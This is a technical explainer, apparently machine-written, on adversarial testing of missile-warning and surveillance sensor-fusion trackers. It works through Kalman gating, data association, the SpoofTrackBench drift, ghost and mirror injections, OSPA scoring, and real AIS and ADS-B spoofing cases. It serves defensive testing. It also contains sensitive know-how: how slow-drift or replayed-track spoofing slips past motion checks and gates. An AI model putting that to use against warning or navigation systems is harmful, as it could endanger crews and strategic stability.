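# Adversarial testing of military warning and surveillance AI: spoofed tracks, missing feeds and deception in sensor fusion

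## How warning systems turn sensor data into tracks and alerts

A military warning system is a network of sensors, computers and people that watches for an attack and alerts commanders in time for them to act. A surveillance system routinely tracks the aircraft, ships, satellites or missiles in an area. Both use sensor fusion, which combines data from radars, infrared satellites, radio receivers and other sources into one estimate of whether an object is present, where it is and what it is. A feed is the stream of data from one sensor or site.

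Warning systems long relied on statistical methods and hand-written rules, but they increasingly use machine learning. In adversarial testing, testers remove or corrupt data in recorded or simulated feeds, or add false or deliberately misleading data, and observe the system's output. To interpret that output, they need to know which processing step each fault affected. This section explains the steps by following a single ballistic missile from launch to alert.

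### From exhaust plume to alert

While a missile's engine burns, infrared satellites detect the heat of its exhaust. One satellite measures little more than the direction of the plume, but a second satellite viewing it from another angle makes it possible to calculate the missile's position in three dimensions. Later the missile climbs into the view of a ground radar, which measures its range and bearing directly. The United States looks for agreement between infrared and radar sensors before it considers an attack confirmed, a rule known as dual phenomenology.

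US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, set out what happens between those sightings and an alert in Strategic Instruction (SI) 534-16, dated September 2011. The Nautilus Institute, a research group, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom of information request. Its director, Peter Hayes (2026), quotes the text at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* and cautions that a later instruction may have replaced it. The instruction's central standard was still in force in December 2022, when a U.S. Space Force (2022) mission directive required the service's warning units to provide reliable and unambiguous data.

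The instruction divides warning into detection, discrimination and notification. The detection role consists of picking out a missile launch or a nuclear explosion against background noise and against the satellites already known to be in orbit. Noise here means such things as aurora, solar glare and interference. Strategic Command is frank about how this goes wrong. If noise or a satellite looks enough like a launch, the sensor system or its operator may send out a notification all the same. (In tracking, the same word has a narrower sense: a detection is a single report by a sensor that something may be at a given place and time.)

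Discrimination is the step that determines whether the event is a threat. Analysts and software examine characteristics such as location and direction of travel. A missile counts as a threat if it could endanger North America, the waters within 100 nautical miles of its coast, Hawaii, US forces, allies or national security interests. The sorting also depends on administrative information. Staff put launches that the United States or Canada planned in advance into a separate class of domestic events, which they subdivide by how likely the sensors are to see them and whether they could become reportable.

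The last step is notification, in which the system sends the results to command centres by computer link or voice, including who was involved, what happened, and when and where. The network sends the same message over a fast path and a slower path that is more likely to survive an attack. Software at the receiving end has to delete the second copy so that one missile does not appear as two missiles.

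Each role has an anomalous report rate, roughly how often it reports things that are not what they seem. Strategic Command describes the relation between that rate and the ability to do the job as adjustable, but adds that "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated." The first step, detecting a possible launch, shows why. If engineers lower the brightness at which a flash counts as a possible launch, the system detects fainter missiles but also more sunlight glinting off clouds, and raising it reduces both. As long as some glints are as bright as the faintest launches, no setting can detect every launch and ignore every glint.

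Zero false reports is a poor pass mark because a system that reports nothing would meet it. A fall in false reports means little until the tester has also counted missed events at the same setting, because the developers may have improved the system or may only have changed the setting.

The instruction also lists the errors expected in theatre reporting, and the list would work quite well as a scoring sheet. A false report describes an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release. A mission failure is a real event that nobody reported. A double release reports one missile under two track numbers. Mistyping puts an event in the wrong category, which matters because the category prompts particular actions further up the chain.

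### Strategic and theatre warning

The right setting depends on who receives the warning. Strategic warning goes to the President, the Secretary of Defense, the Canadian government and a few others, and concerns attacks that could lead to a decision about nuclear weapons. The instruction requires it to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, and the false warnings of 1979 to 1983 show why those requirements matter.

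Theatre warning serves forces in a region, who may have only minutes to take cover or fire an interceptor at a short-range missile. Theatre commanders therefore adopted a strategy that the instruction calls "assured" warning, a little misleadingly, since it assures speed. The first report goes out as fast as possible with an estimated time and place of impact, and later reports refine it. Strategic Command acknowledges that this means "accepting the increased likelihood of false event reports." The tradeoff is sensible for a unit under fire, because spending some minutes in a shelter after a false alarm is better than risking lives with a late one.

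Hayes notes that theatre and strategic warning use the same infrared satellites and Colorado control station, although their data leaves over separate networks. A fault in a shared satellite or ground station can therefore affect both sets of users. A tester who examines only the theatre network, whose users tolerate false reports, may miss the fault's effect on strategic users, who do not tolerate them.

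In peacetime, a theatre operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice, which guards against accidental releases. In a crisis or war, the site commander may reduce this to one, and the number of missiles also rises. Hayes cites six to twenty as typical for a quiet shift at the Colorado station, whereas combatants in a war may fire hundreds in a day. Results from a test at peacetime settings may therefore not hold for the configuration operators would use in a crisis.

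Hayes objects to the word "unambiguous", arguing that real information is usually degraded and that anyone who designs systems and procedures on the assumption that it is clear will often be misled. The objection is fair, but the drafters of the instruction also conceded that anomalous reports will always occur, so they can hardly have meant that every sensor report is beyond doubt. The two passages are compatible if the chain as a whole has to resolve the ambiguity before a warning reaches national leaders, by comparing sensors and having people assess the result. On that reading, the hard case is a false event that looks consistent across sensors.

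### How a tracker follows one object

Discrimination depends on where a missile is going, which a single detection cannot show. The system therefore combines many detections into a track, a running estimate of one object's position, motion and identity. Each time new data arrive, the tracker predicts where the object should be, discards detections too far from that prediction, matches the remaining detections to tracks, and corrects the estimate.

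Prediction requires some assumption about how the object moves. *State Estimation* (Li, 2026) shows how much this assumption can narrow the possible locations, using the example of an object that was in Shanghai an hour ago. If nobody knows what the object is, it could now be anywhere. If it is an aeroplane, it is somewhere in East Asia. If it is an aeroplane that has spent the hour flying west, it is near Wuhan.

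The standard way to turn this into arithmetic is the Kalman filter, which Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, derive for robots and driverless cars in the same form that radar trackers use. The filter carries two things forward: x, a list of numbers such as position and velocity, and P, a matrix that records how uncertain each number is and how their errors go together. The prediction step is

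x⁻ = F x  and  P⁻ = F P Fᵀ + Q

where the minus sign marks a predicted value and the raised T means that the matrix is transposed. F is the motion model. In the simplest version it moves the object along at constant velocity. Q adds uncertainty for everything the model leaves out, above all manoeuvres. A designer who expects sharp turns chooses a large Q, and pays for it at the next step.

That step is the gate, the region around the predicted position within which the tracker will consider a detection at all. For each detection z, the tracker computes the miss, y, and the spread it should expect in that miss, S:

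y = z − H x⁻  and  S = H P⁻ Hᵀ + R

H converts the state into the quantities that the sensor measures, and R is the sensor's own error. The detection passes the gate if

d² = yᵀ S⁻¹ y ≤ γ

The Mahalanobis distance, d, measures a miss in units of expected error, so a five-kilometre miss counts for more when the track's position is well known than when it is uncertain. For a sensor that measures two quantities, such as range and bearing, Gammelli and colleagues give the usual limit, γ, as about 9.21, which lets through 99 per cent of true detections if the assumed error sizes are right. A larger Q increases S and widens the gate, which lets in more clutter (detections from noise, weather, terrain and other things that are not targets).

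In an invented example, a track places a missile 100 kilometres downrange, moving at 2 kilometres a second. The next data arrive five seconds later, when its predicted position is 110 kilometres. If the prediction has a standard error of 2 kilometres and the sensor has one of 1 kilometre, S is 4 + 1 = 5. With one measured quantity, the 99 per cent limit is about 6.63, so the gate extends 5.8 kilometres either side of the prediction. Two detections fall inside it, at 112 and 107 kilometres, and at most one of them is the missile.

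### Which detection belongs to which track

Data association settles that question, and there are two classical ways to do it. One, global nearest neighbour, compares all tracks and all gated detections together and selects the single one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance, usually with the Hungarian algorithm, a standard solution to assignment problems. In the example, it uses the detection at 112 and drops the one at 107.

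Joint probabilistic data association uses every detection in the gate instead of choosing one. It computes the probability that each detection belongs to the track and the probability that none does, then takes a weighted average over these cases. It is called "joint" because it computes the probabilities for neighbouring tracks together, so that one detection is not counted in full for two tracks.

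The update then blends prediction and measurement. For a single detection it reads

K = P⁻ Hᵀ S⁻¹,  x = x⁻ + K y,  P = (I − K H) P⁻

with I the identity matrix. K, the Kalman gain, sets how far the estimate moves towards the detection: a long way if the prediction was vague and the sensor is precise, hardly at all in the opposite case. In the example K is 4/5. Global nearest neighbour moves the track from 110 to 111.6 kilometres and shrinks its standard error from 2 kilometres to 0.9.

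Suppose the joint method assigns a probability of 0.59 to the detection at 112 kilometres, 0.36 to the one at 107 and 0.05 to neither. The three cases would put the missile at 111.6, 107.6 and 110.0 kilometres, and their weighted average is 110.1. The standard error is 2.1 kilometres, slightly larger than before any data arrived, because the formula adds the disagreement between the cases to the uncertainty within each. Gammelli and colleagues regard this as the method's strength, since the stated error stays realistic when it is unclear which detection, if any, came from the missile.

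A false detection can mislead either method. If the detection at 107 was false, it has pulled the joint method's track a kilometre and a half away from the better estimate. If the one at 112 was false, global nearest neighbour has followed it and still reports an error of less than a kilometre. *SpoofTrackBench* (Le and Le, 2025), a benchmark for testing radar trackers against false detections, contrasts the joint method's probabilistic dilution with nearest neighbour's rejection by threshold. The contrast is helpful but makes nearest neighbour look somewhat better than it is, because both methods use a gate and only detections outside it are rejected.

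When two objects fly close together, the joint method tends to merge their tracks until they are indistinguishable, an effect that *Track Coalescence and Repulsion in Multitarget Tracking* (2023) analyses in detail. One variant reduces the merging by pruning some of the possible pairings, but it performs worse where clutter is heavy and sensors miss many detections. A third family, multiple-hypothesis tracking, postpones the decision by keeping several competing histories for a few rounds of data and pruning the unlikely ones as evidence comes in. This helps in crowded scenes but takes more computing time.

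### Starting and dropping tracks

Detections that match no existing track may be the first sign of a new object, or they may be clutter. A common rule confirms a new track only after M detections in the last N scans. Designers also set the anomalous report rate through their choice of M and N. Suppose that clutter has a 10 per cent chance per scan of producing a detection in the right place, that a real object shows up in 70 per cent of scans, and that scans are independent. Requiring two detections in five scans confirms a real object 97 per cent of the time and a phantom 8 per cent of the time. Requiring three in five cuts the phantoms to under 1 per cent, but it confirms only 84 per cent of real objects within those five scans, and the rest take longer to confirm.

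That calculation depends heavily on the independence assumption. Ordinary clutter comes and goes, so it rarely passes the test three times. An opponent who creates a false object can make it recur in every scan, and the stricter rule then causes only a short delay. This is the practical difference between a false track, which arises from clutter or an association error, and a spoofed track, which someone creates deliberately.

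When an established track receives no detection, the tracker lets it coast. It moves the estimate along the predicted path, enlarges the uncertainty and lowers a score that represents the track's chance of survival. The tracker resumes normal updates if detections return and deletes the track if the gap lasts too long. Testers should check how coasting affects the gate, which grows with the uncertainty, so a track that has lost its feed will accept detections from a wider area when data return. A few seconds of missing data, which looks like a mild fault on its own, can therefore make a second fault much more damaging.

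Errors at this level carry into later stages. A wrong association distorts the track's velocity, which shifts the predicted point of impact, and discrimination depends largely on that point. If a tracker starts a second track on an object it already follows, the operators may see two missiles, which is one way the double release in Strategic Command's list of errors can occur.

In a large network, each node (a sensor site or processor that shares tracks with others) may run its own tracker and pass on the results. This saves bandwidth but can cause double counting. If two nodes have used the same measurements and a fusion centre treats their tracks as independent, the combined track will have a smaller stated error than the evidence supports. Gammelli and colleagues recommend a cautious formula called covariance intersection when it is unknown how much information two tracks share. The formula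 gives up some precision to avoid overstating it.

### Where learned models enter

Neural networks can take over any or all of these steps. At the front end, they replace the rule that separates targets from clutter. *Transformer Based Multi-Target Bernoulli Tracking for Maritime Radar* (2025), which Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group supported, uses a transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, to find targets among the brief, sharp echoes that radar receives from a rough sea. A statistical tracker then follows the targets, and the network's scores help decide when to start a new track. The combination outperformed existing methods in every scenario tested, but the researchers left closely spaced targets and the network's computing time for later work. A network can learn the regularities of sea clutter from examples, but an opponent's false echoes need not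 share them.

*Bayesian Multiobject Tracking With Neural-Enhanced Motion and Measurement Models* (2025) describes designs in which a neural network associates data and starts and drops tracks, while a Kalman filter computes the estimate. Le and Le propose a similar design in which a network that operates on graphs does the assignment. Other systems go further and use one recurrent network for association, update and track management, with no explicit model of motion. When the steps are separate, a tester can find the one that failed by logging which detections passed the gate and which one the tracker used. With a single network, the tester sees only the inputs and outputs and has to infer what happened in between.

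A neural network trained on examples can also fuse the sensor data, in place of hand-written rules. Gammelli and colleagues distinguish designs by the stage at which they combine the data. Early fusion combines raw measurements, which preserves the most information but requires high bandwidth and precise alignment of the sensors. Late fusion combines finished detections or tracks, which is less demanding but makes upstream errors difficult to undo. Many current systems fall between the two. A separate network condenses each sensor's data into features, and another network merges the features on a common map.

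Most of these arrangements still pass their results to a filter, which needs a measurement and an estimate of its error. A learned detector can strongly influence the track through that estimate, R in the equations above. In the earlier example, the sensor's standard error was 1 kilometre and the track moved 80 per cent of the way towards the detection. If a network reported the same detection with an error of half a kilometre, the track would move 94 per cent of the way. An overconfident network therefore does harm even when its detections are no worse than before, and a test that checks only whether it found the object will miss the problem.

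How much of this has reached nuclear warning is not public. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, expect AI to enter mainly through strategic warning and decision support, with AI fusion used to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. They infer this from official statements and have no description of a fielded system. In the firmest of those statements, its 2025 testimony to Congress, Strategic Command called AI central to modernising nuclear command and control and said humans would keep the final decision on nuclear use. Reducing false positives normally slows confirmation, as the arithmetic of track confirmation shows. A better model can improve both by separating launches from glints more accurately than the old rules did. Testing is needed to establish whether a given model does this, and whether it still does when an adversary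 is trying to prevent it.

### What the Pentagon is asking for

In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine. According to *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026), the tool is meant to fuse live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor feeds, geospatial data and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. The unit says existing tools have trouble telling closely spaced objects apart, following emerging threats and keeping their threat models up to date. The first of these problems also causes tracks to merge.

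The software must display results within five seconds of receiving data, and the unit would prefer two. An intercontinental missile near the end of its powered flight travels about 35 kilometres in five seconds. The limit also makes it hard to use methods that wait for more evidence before producing a result. The software has to handle 20 to 30 megabytes a minute, with bursts of up to five gigabytes, which is roughly three to four hours of the ordinary flow. A tester would want to measure the delay during a burst, since a real attack might produce that load.

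The system is to produce alerts with confidence scores. These scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that alerts marked 90 per cent are right about nine times in ten. Scores that are calibrated on ordinary data may not stay calibrated under attack. The alerts are to support three ways of working. With an analyst in the loop, a person acts on the alert before anything else happens. With a human on the loop, the process runs by itself while a person supervises and can step in. In an automated workflow, the alert goes straight to other machines, and the unit asks for interfaces that can drive command-and-control software directly.

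Strategic Command's assurance about human judgement concerns the decision to use nuclear weapons, so it is consistent with all of this. But people may become involved later than they used to, after software has already gated, associated, fused and scored the evidence. Vendors have to demonstrate significant gains in speed and accuracy over existing systems in detecting, characterising and attributing events, but they could meet that standard on clean data.

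Testers can stress the chain from sensor to alert in four ways. They insert false detections, labelled for later tracing, to see whether the tracker creates tracks for objects that do not exist. They cut, delay or degrade a feed to check whether the system detects the gap and reports its uncertainty correctly. They corrupt the data that a legitimate sensor or node passes on, so that wrong information arrives from a source that has been reliable. They also use a red team, a group of testers who play the opponent, to deceive the system and its operators and adapt the deception as they learn what works.

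## Testing against spoofed detections

A spoofed detection reaches the tracker in the same format as a real one, with a position, a time and an error estimate, and nothing in it marks it as false. If it falls within an existing track's gate, the region where the tracker expects the object's next detection, it can pull that track away from the real object. If it falls outside every gate, it can only start a new track.

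Testers reproduce spoofed detections without transmitting anything. They copy a log of recorded or simulated detections, add false entries to the copy, and give each one a label that only the scoring software can read. They run the tracker on both logs with the same settings and random seed, so any difference between the two sets of tracks comes from the injected entries. The labels let them trace a bad track back to the scan in which it first used a false detection.

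### Drift, ghost and mirror

In SpoofTrackBench, their October 2025 benchmark, Le and Le define three kinds of injection. In a drift injection, the false position is the true one plus an offset that grows with time:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + α t v̂

Here xₜ is the true position at time t, α is the rate of drift and v̂ is its direction. If α is 2 metres per second, the reported position is 2 metres off after one second and 120 metres after a minute. Each step is small enough to stay inside the gate, and a tracker that estimates velocity will treat the growing offset as motion.

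A ghost is a detection with no corresponding object. Testers should distinguish ghosts scattered at random, which behave like clutter, from ghosts that follow a steady path, which become spoofed tracks.

A mirror injection reflects an object's path across a line. For the line x = x₀, a detection at (x, y) produces a false one at (2x₀ − x, y). If x₀ = 0, a drone 300 metres east of the line and flying east at 20 metres a second gets a twin 300 metres west of the line, flying west at the same speed. The twin turns and accelerates as a real drone does, so a motion model can't be used to reject it. Far from the line, the tracker gives the twin its own track. Near the line, the two sets of detections converge, and the tracker may swap them.

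### How one ghost moves a track

Suppose a track's true detection lands exactly on the predicted position and a ghost appears 200 metres to the east. Misses have an expected standard deviation of 100 metres, and the gain is 0.5, so the tracker moves halfway towards any detection it accepts. The ghost is two standard deviations away, inside the 99 per cent gate, which extends to about 258 metres.

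Joint probabilistic data association (JPDA) weights each detection by the height of a bell curve, exp(−d²/2), where d is the miss in units of spread. The true detection gets a weight of 1 and the ghost gets 0.135. Ignoring the chance that neither is right, the ghost's share is 0.135/1.135, or about 12 per cent. The weighted average miss is 24 metres, and the track moves 12 metres east. Global nearest neighbour (GNN) selects the true detection, so its track does not move.

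Twelve metres sounds harmless, but the ghost can return. If it stays 200 metres from the object, the error is 21 metres after the second scan and 51 metres after the tenth, because each step towards the ghost increases its weight in the next scan. The error keeps creeping up towards 100 metres, halfway between the object and the ghost. (This assumes a fixed spread and gain, and a tracker that does not revise its velocity estimate. A real one would, and the track might move faster.)

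The example makes nearest neighbour look better than it is, because real detections scatter around the prediction. Suppose the true detection lands 150 metres to the west and the ghost 100 metres to the east. Nearest neighbour picks the ghost and moves the track 50 metres east. The true detection would have moved it 75 metres west, so the track ends up 125 metres from where it should be, with a smaller reported uncertainty than before. The joint method gives the ghost 65 per cent of the weight and moves the track 6 metres east, 81 metres from where it should be.

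Nearest neighbour also does worse when the sensor misses the object. In the first example, the ghost would then be the only detection in the gate, and the track would jump 100 metres. The joint method would move the track less, because it assigns some probability to the possibility that no detection belongs to the track. Sensors miss real objects quite often, so a ghost that appears in every scan will regularly be alone in the gate. Testers should vary the detection rate along with the ghost's position, because a test in which the sensor always detects the object will make nearest neighbour look safer than it is.

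### What SpoofTrackBench found

Le and Le draw on recordings from Hampton University's Skyler radar, but the experiment they describe is a simulation of three moving objects and one stationary one. The moving objects have the same dimensions and the same radar signature, so the tracker has to tell them apart by position and motion. The software cycles through the three injections and varies the random seed, the noise, the timing of the injection and the number of objects. It keeps clean and spoofed detections in separate logs. The results give the distance in metres between the estimated and true paths:

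| Injection | GNN | JPDA |
|---|---|---|
| Drift | 77.1 | 66.1 |
| Ghost | 66.3 | 77.1 |
| Mirror | 72.1 | 75.4 |

Averaged over the three injections, the trackers' errors differ by a metre, but the joint method does better under drift and worse under ghosts. The ghost result is consistent with the arithmetic above, but the drift result is harder to explain. Le and Le credit the continuity that a Kalman filter gives the joint method, but a nearest-neighbour tracker normally uses the same filter. The joint method's allowance for "no detection" may make it respond a little less to each shifted report, which would reduce the error, though the experiment does not isolate that effect.

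It is also unclear which algorithm produced the first column. Le and Le use "GNN" for global nearest neighbour and propose a graph neural network to make that method's assignments. They then attribute GNN's good result on ghosts both to its "message-passing architecture", which only the graph network has, and to its rule of picking the closest detection in the gate, which is how nearest neighbour works. Readers therefore cannot tell from this table whether the old method or the learned one resists ghosts.

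The table also doesn't give the spread of results or the number of runs, so an 11-metre difference could be chance. It has no row for a run without spoofing, so it doesn't show how much error spoofing adds. Some of its averages are wrong too. It gives an overall average of 76.2 metres, but its six results average 72.3, and it gives a GNN average of 72.5 metres, but the GNN rows average 71.8. The "normalized impact" column is the same error divided by 500 metres, so it adds no evidence.

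The method is still useful because it provides the separate logs, labelled injections and recorded seeds that a tester needs. Anyone who repeats the runs can add the clean baseline, but the table is weak evidence for preferring one tracker to the other.

### Scoring a run

Le and Le measure the error for each real object, so the figures in their table exclude tracks of objects that do not exist. This is a serious gap for ghost injections, because a nearest-neighbour tracker may ignore the ghost when it updates the real track and then use the leftover detection to start a phantom track.

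The optimal subpattern assignment (OSPA) distance puts both kinds of error into one number. In the definition that *A New Optimal Subpattern Assignment (OSPA) Metric for Multi-target Filtering* (2023) restates, the scorer pairs true objects with tracks so that the total distance is as small as possible. The scorer then caps each distance at a cut-off, c, and charges the full cut-off for every object or track left over:

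OSPA = [ (1/n) ( Σ min(dᵢ, c)ᵖ + cᵖ (n − m) ) ]^(1/p)

Here n is the larger of the two counts, m is the smaller, dᵢ is the distance between the items in pair i, and p controls how heavily large errors count. With p = 1 the result is a plain average. *A shrinkage probability hypothesis density filter for multitarget tracking* (2011) gives the expression for the case needed here, where one item is compared with two.

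In the first example, with one real object and a cut-off of 100 metres, the joint method reports one track, 12 metres out, and scores 12. If nearest neighbour reports the object's exact position but also a phantom track, it scores (0 + 100)/2 = 50. Nearest neighbour is then 12 metres better on position error alone but clearly worse on OSPA. If the tester lowers the cut-off to 20 metres, nearest neighbour scores 10 and is better on OSPA too. The cut-off determines how heavily a phantom is penalised compared with an inaccurate track, so testers need to set it before they see any results.

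The averaging can also hide a phantom. If ten real objects each have a track 12 metres off, adding one phantom raises the score only from 12 to 20. For a missile warning system, one phantom among ten real tracks may matter as much as one on an empty screen. A later metric, generalised OSPA (GOSPA), avoids this by adding a fixed penalty for each missed object and each false track, however many objects there are.

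OSPA compares positions one instant at a time, so its score does not change if a mirror injection makes two tracks swap objects. *A Solution for Large-scale Multi-object Tracking* (2018) calls the inconsistent treatment of switched and broken tracks the metric's main drawback, and uses a version called OSPA⁽²⁾ that compares whole tracks over a period. *Probabilistic GOSPA* (2024) objects that OSPA and GOSPA both ignore the uncertainty a tracker reports. A track that is 80 metres off gets the same score whether its stated error is 100 metres or 10 metres, although an operator shown the 10-metre figure would have no reason to suspect so large an error.

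### Real spoofing at sea and in the air

Ships and aircraft provide real examples because they broadcast their own positions unencrypted, ships through the Automatic Identification System (AIS) and aircraft through Automatic Dependent Surveillance–Broadcast (ADS-B). Both systems normally get the position from satellite navigation such as GPS. ADS-B has no authentication (Senn, Tresoldi and colleagues, 2025), so an attacker can broadcast signals for a nonexistent aircraft or give a false position for a real one.

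In most recorded cases, counterfeit navigation signals cause a ship's receiver to compute a wrong position, which its transmitter then broadcasts. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) searched the AIS reports of more than 367,000 vessels from late November 2024 to early February 2025. They found 17,936 episodes of physically implausible movement, with a median length of 40 minutes, and 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of which show strong evidence of spoofing. One hotspot was in the Red Sea near Sudan. The container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground there in May 2025 after a spoofing incident, and the same pattern was already visible in the January data.

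*Global Incidents of Aviation Spoofing in 2024-2025* (Lo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes similar activity in aircraft data, where airliners appear to jump away from their routes and fly in circles. The circles are 2 to 11 kilometres across in Russia but 60 to 400 metres across in Myanmar. Lo and colleagues infer that the spoofing is aimed at drones of different sizes and affects airliners incidentally.

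Some operators falsify their own broadcasts. An investigation by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London found at least 12 sanctioned Russian tankers in the Black Sea sending false positions from identical devices, according to h.ua's Ukrainian news report *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026). Six of them broadcast two positions at once. One of the six, the *Pirop*, appeared on 27 August 2026 both near the Bosporus and about 800 kilometres away along the Turkish coast, according to FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Fakes Ship Locations to Evade Drones* (2026).

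Over three hours on 1 March 2025, collision-avoidance systems on ten aircraft approaching Reagan National Airport in Washington warned of another aircraft close by. Eight crews received instructions to manoeuvre and three abandoned their landings. The pilots saw nothing, and controllers had no known traffic there on radar. Longo, Ratto and colleagues (2026), who reconstructed the episode in *Unknown Target* from public radio and ADS-B recordings, consider it consistent with a deliberate attack. According to a congressional letter, however, the Federal Aviation Administration attributed the interference to anti-drone equipment that the US Secret Service was running near the approach path. If the equipment caused the warnings by accident, the track was false but not spoofed, though the crews received the same warnings either way.

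These cases do not look much like the three injections in SpoofTrackBench. The typical recorded event is a sudden jump followed by a circle, a straight line or a fixed point. This pattern may reflect the search method more than how spoofers behave, because Raymaker and colleagues look for implausible movement and acknowledge that they may miss interference that stays within plausible limits. Any archive built this way probably under-represents slow drift, so testers still have to inject it.

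### From recordings to test data

Clean recordings are easier to use. *Stone Soup* (2025) treats recorded ADS-B positions of aircraft over Great Britain as the truth and simulates what two radars, at Manchester and Heathrow airports, would detect, which comes to 84 aircraft. A tester can then add labelled false detections and score the tracker against the recorded flights. The traffic is realistic, and the truth is known as long as nobody was spoofing the aircraft when the recording was made.

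A recording of a real attack contains the false positions but not the true ones, so testers need another source for those. Lo and colleagues interpolate between the last good report before the attack and the first one after it, which works only if the aircraft held its course. They also use flight plans and multilateration, a method that locates an aircraft from the times at which several ground stations receive its signal. Testers can also extract the shape of a real displacement, such as a jump followed by a circle, and apply it to a clean recording. This keeps the opponent's actual pattern and provides the true positions needed for scoring.

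Real incidents are also hard to label. South Korea's military announced GPS jamming in November 2024, but *AIS-Based Maritime GNSS RFI Monitoring With Multi-Vessel Coherence and Communication-Integrity Artifact Mitigation* (2026) notes that such announcements lack the times and places needed to label single incidents. Of the 31 hotspots that Raymaker and colleagues found, 13 match incidents documented elsewhere. The only evidence for the other 18 is the detection method itself, so a tester who used them to grade a similar detector would largely be checking the method against its own output.

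Recordings are also sparse when they would be most relevant. Lo and colleagues saw spoofing near the India–Pakistan border almost daily from mid-2024, then a gap in late April and early May 2025, during air combat between the two countries. They think the spoofing probably continued but went unrecorded because airliners, whose broadcasts reveal it, were avoiding the area. An archive of civil traffic will therefore contain much peacetime interference but little from a crisis. It contains no missiles, since missiles do not broadcast their positions. For missile warning, the recordings are useful mainly as a source of deception patterns that testers can apply to simulated radar or infrared detections.

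### Checks on motion

The simplest defence is to check whether an object could have moved as reported. Raymaker and colleagues flag a ship's report if it implies a speed above 60 knots, lies more than 5 kilometres from a Kalman filter's prediction, or puts the ship on land. They count an episode only if at least 70 per cent of the points in a 30-minute window are flagged. The exact distance threshold matters little for large events, since every hotspot remained when they varied it from 2 to 10 kilometres.

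A false track that drifts slowly can pass checks on individual reports. Suppose a ship's reported position moves away from its true position at 1 knot, and reports arrive every three minutes. Each report adds 93 metres of error, far below a threshold of 5 kilometres. After ten hours the reported position is wrong by 18.5 kilometres, but no report has failed a check unless the false path crossed land. The filter makes the drift harder to detect by absorbing it into its estimate of the ship's velocity.

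Motion checks also raise false alarms. Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, examined 607 million aircraft reports from Northeast Asia between December 2025 and February 2026. During the five weeks covered by an official warning about GPS, 54,309 reports implied a speed above 650 metres a second. Many such jumps come from errors in the clocks of volunteers' receivers, which make ordinary movement look impossibly fast. Park and colleagues checked whether each suspect position fitted the reports around it and kept only 3,065 as real anomalies. These formed 250 clusters, compared with none in the four weeks before the warning. Testers can inject clock errors along with spoofed positions to see whether the system can tell them apart.

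Aircraft also broadcast indicators of the quality of their position data, but more than 99 per cent of the confirmed anomalies kept a high rating. A fusion system that weights each report by its stated quality would have given these false positions close to full weight.

### Comparing ships with one another

A counterfeit navigation signal tends to affect every receiver in an area. *SeaSpoofFinder* (Winkel, Willems and colleagues, 2026) uses this to separate spoofing from faults on a single ship. Its rule requires the reported positions of at least two ships to jump from the same area, typically 10 kilometres in radius, to destinations within about 10 metres of each other. The rule found repeated activity in the Baltic, the Black Sea and around Haifa. It also flagged a daily pattern near Amsterdam that was probably an artefact of the data.

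The drawback is that the rule excludes any attack on one ship. Raymaker and colleagues also set aside anomalies that affect a single vessel, and their cleaning step discards vessels that stay within half a kilometre. A tanker that broadcast only a frozen false position would be removed before any test ran. The Black Sea tankers were exposed because their coordinates lacked the small variation normal for a ship on water, and because all the frozen messages came at 08:13 UTC. A false position with realistic scatter would pass a check for that variation, so testers should inject false positions both with and without scatter.

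### Comparing independent measurements

An aircraft's barometric altimeter measures height from air pressure, so false satellite signals don't affect it. A sudden change in the gap between its reading and the satellite-derived height therefore suggests spoofing. Lo and colleagues illustrate this with a Mongolian airliner whose reported position jumped to Smolensk in December 2023, but they know of no public spoofing map that uses the check. The check will miss a false signal that shifts the aircraft's reported position sideways without changing its height. It also fails if someone invents the whole message, since the forger supplies both heights.

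Radar provides stronger evidence because it measures position without relying on what the aircraft broadcasts. In Le and Le's design, the fusion centre issues a warning when radar and ADS-B disagree. This would catch a common kind of ghost, the copy of a real flight. In early 2026, a member of a flight-tracking forum traced a ghost from Munich to Algiers that seemed to repeat an airliner's path from two days before (*Bogus tracks GL7T D-AGLO 3C5D8F*, 2026). A live camera at the Munich runway showed no such jet. The evidence is only a hobbyist's, but the case is useful to testers because a copied flight passes every motion check, and they can create one by replaying an old track with new timestamps.

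Radar and broadcasts can disagree without any deception. An aircraft may be below the radar's horizon, and military aircraft often fly without broadcasting, so a system that treats every mismatch as an attack will generate many false alarms.

Agreement between sensor data and a report can also mislead. *Mystery Flight From Rome to Tehran* (Cenciotti, 2026) describes an unidentified business jet that flew between the two cities on 3 November 2026 under an apparently fictitious identity. The aircraft was real, so radar would have confirmed its position. A fusion system that treats a confirmed position as support for the whole report would then have raised its confidence in the reported identity too. To catch this error, a tester has to score identity separately from position, and the system needs evidence of identity, such as a flight plan or a registration record.

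## Testing against compromised nodes and corrupted messages

A sensor's report usually reaches the fused picture through a network. A node tracks an object and sends the result in a message to other nodes or to a fusion centre. A fault or an attacker can change the message in transit, and an attacker who controls the node can write a false one. Testers imitate both cases by editing recorded messages before the fusion software reads them.

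### How bad messages show up

The simplest fault is an altered value. Shifting the position of one object has the same effect as a drift or ghost injection, but shifting the node's own reported position or heading moves every track the node sends. If a radar's reported heading is wrong by one degree, an object 300 kilometres away appears about 5 kilometres from its true position. If a second radar detects the same objects, the screen may fill with pairs of tracks, all displaced in the same direction around the first radar, which suggests that the first radar is the cause.

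The harm from a wrong timestamp depends on the object's speed. In the earlier missile example, the object moves at 2 kilometres a second and the gate reaches 5.8 kilometres either side of the prediction. A one-second clock error displaces a report by 2 kilometres, and the tracker accepts it. A three-second error displaces it by 6 kilometres, so the tracker rejects it and may start a second track. For an airliner, a one-second error displaces the report by only about 250 metres, so a network can pass a timing test with aircraft and fail the same test with missiles.

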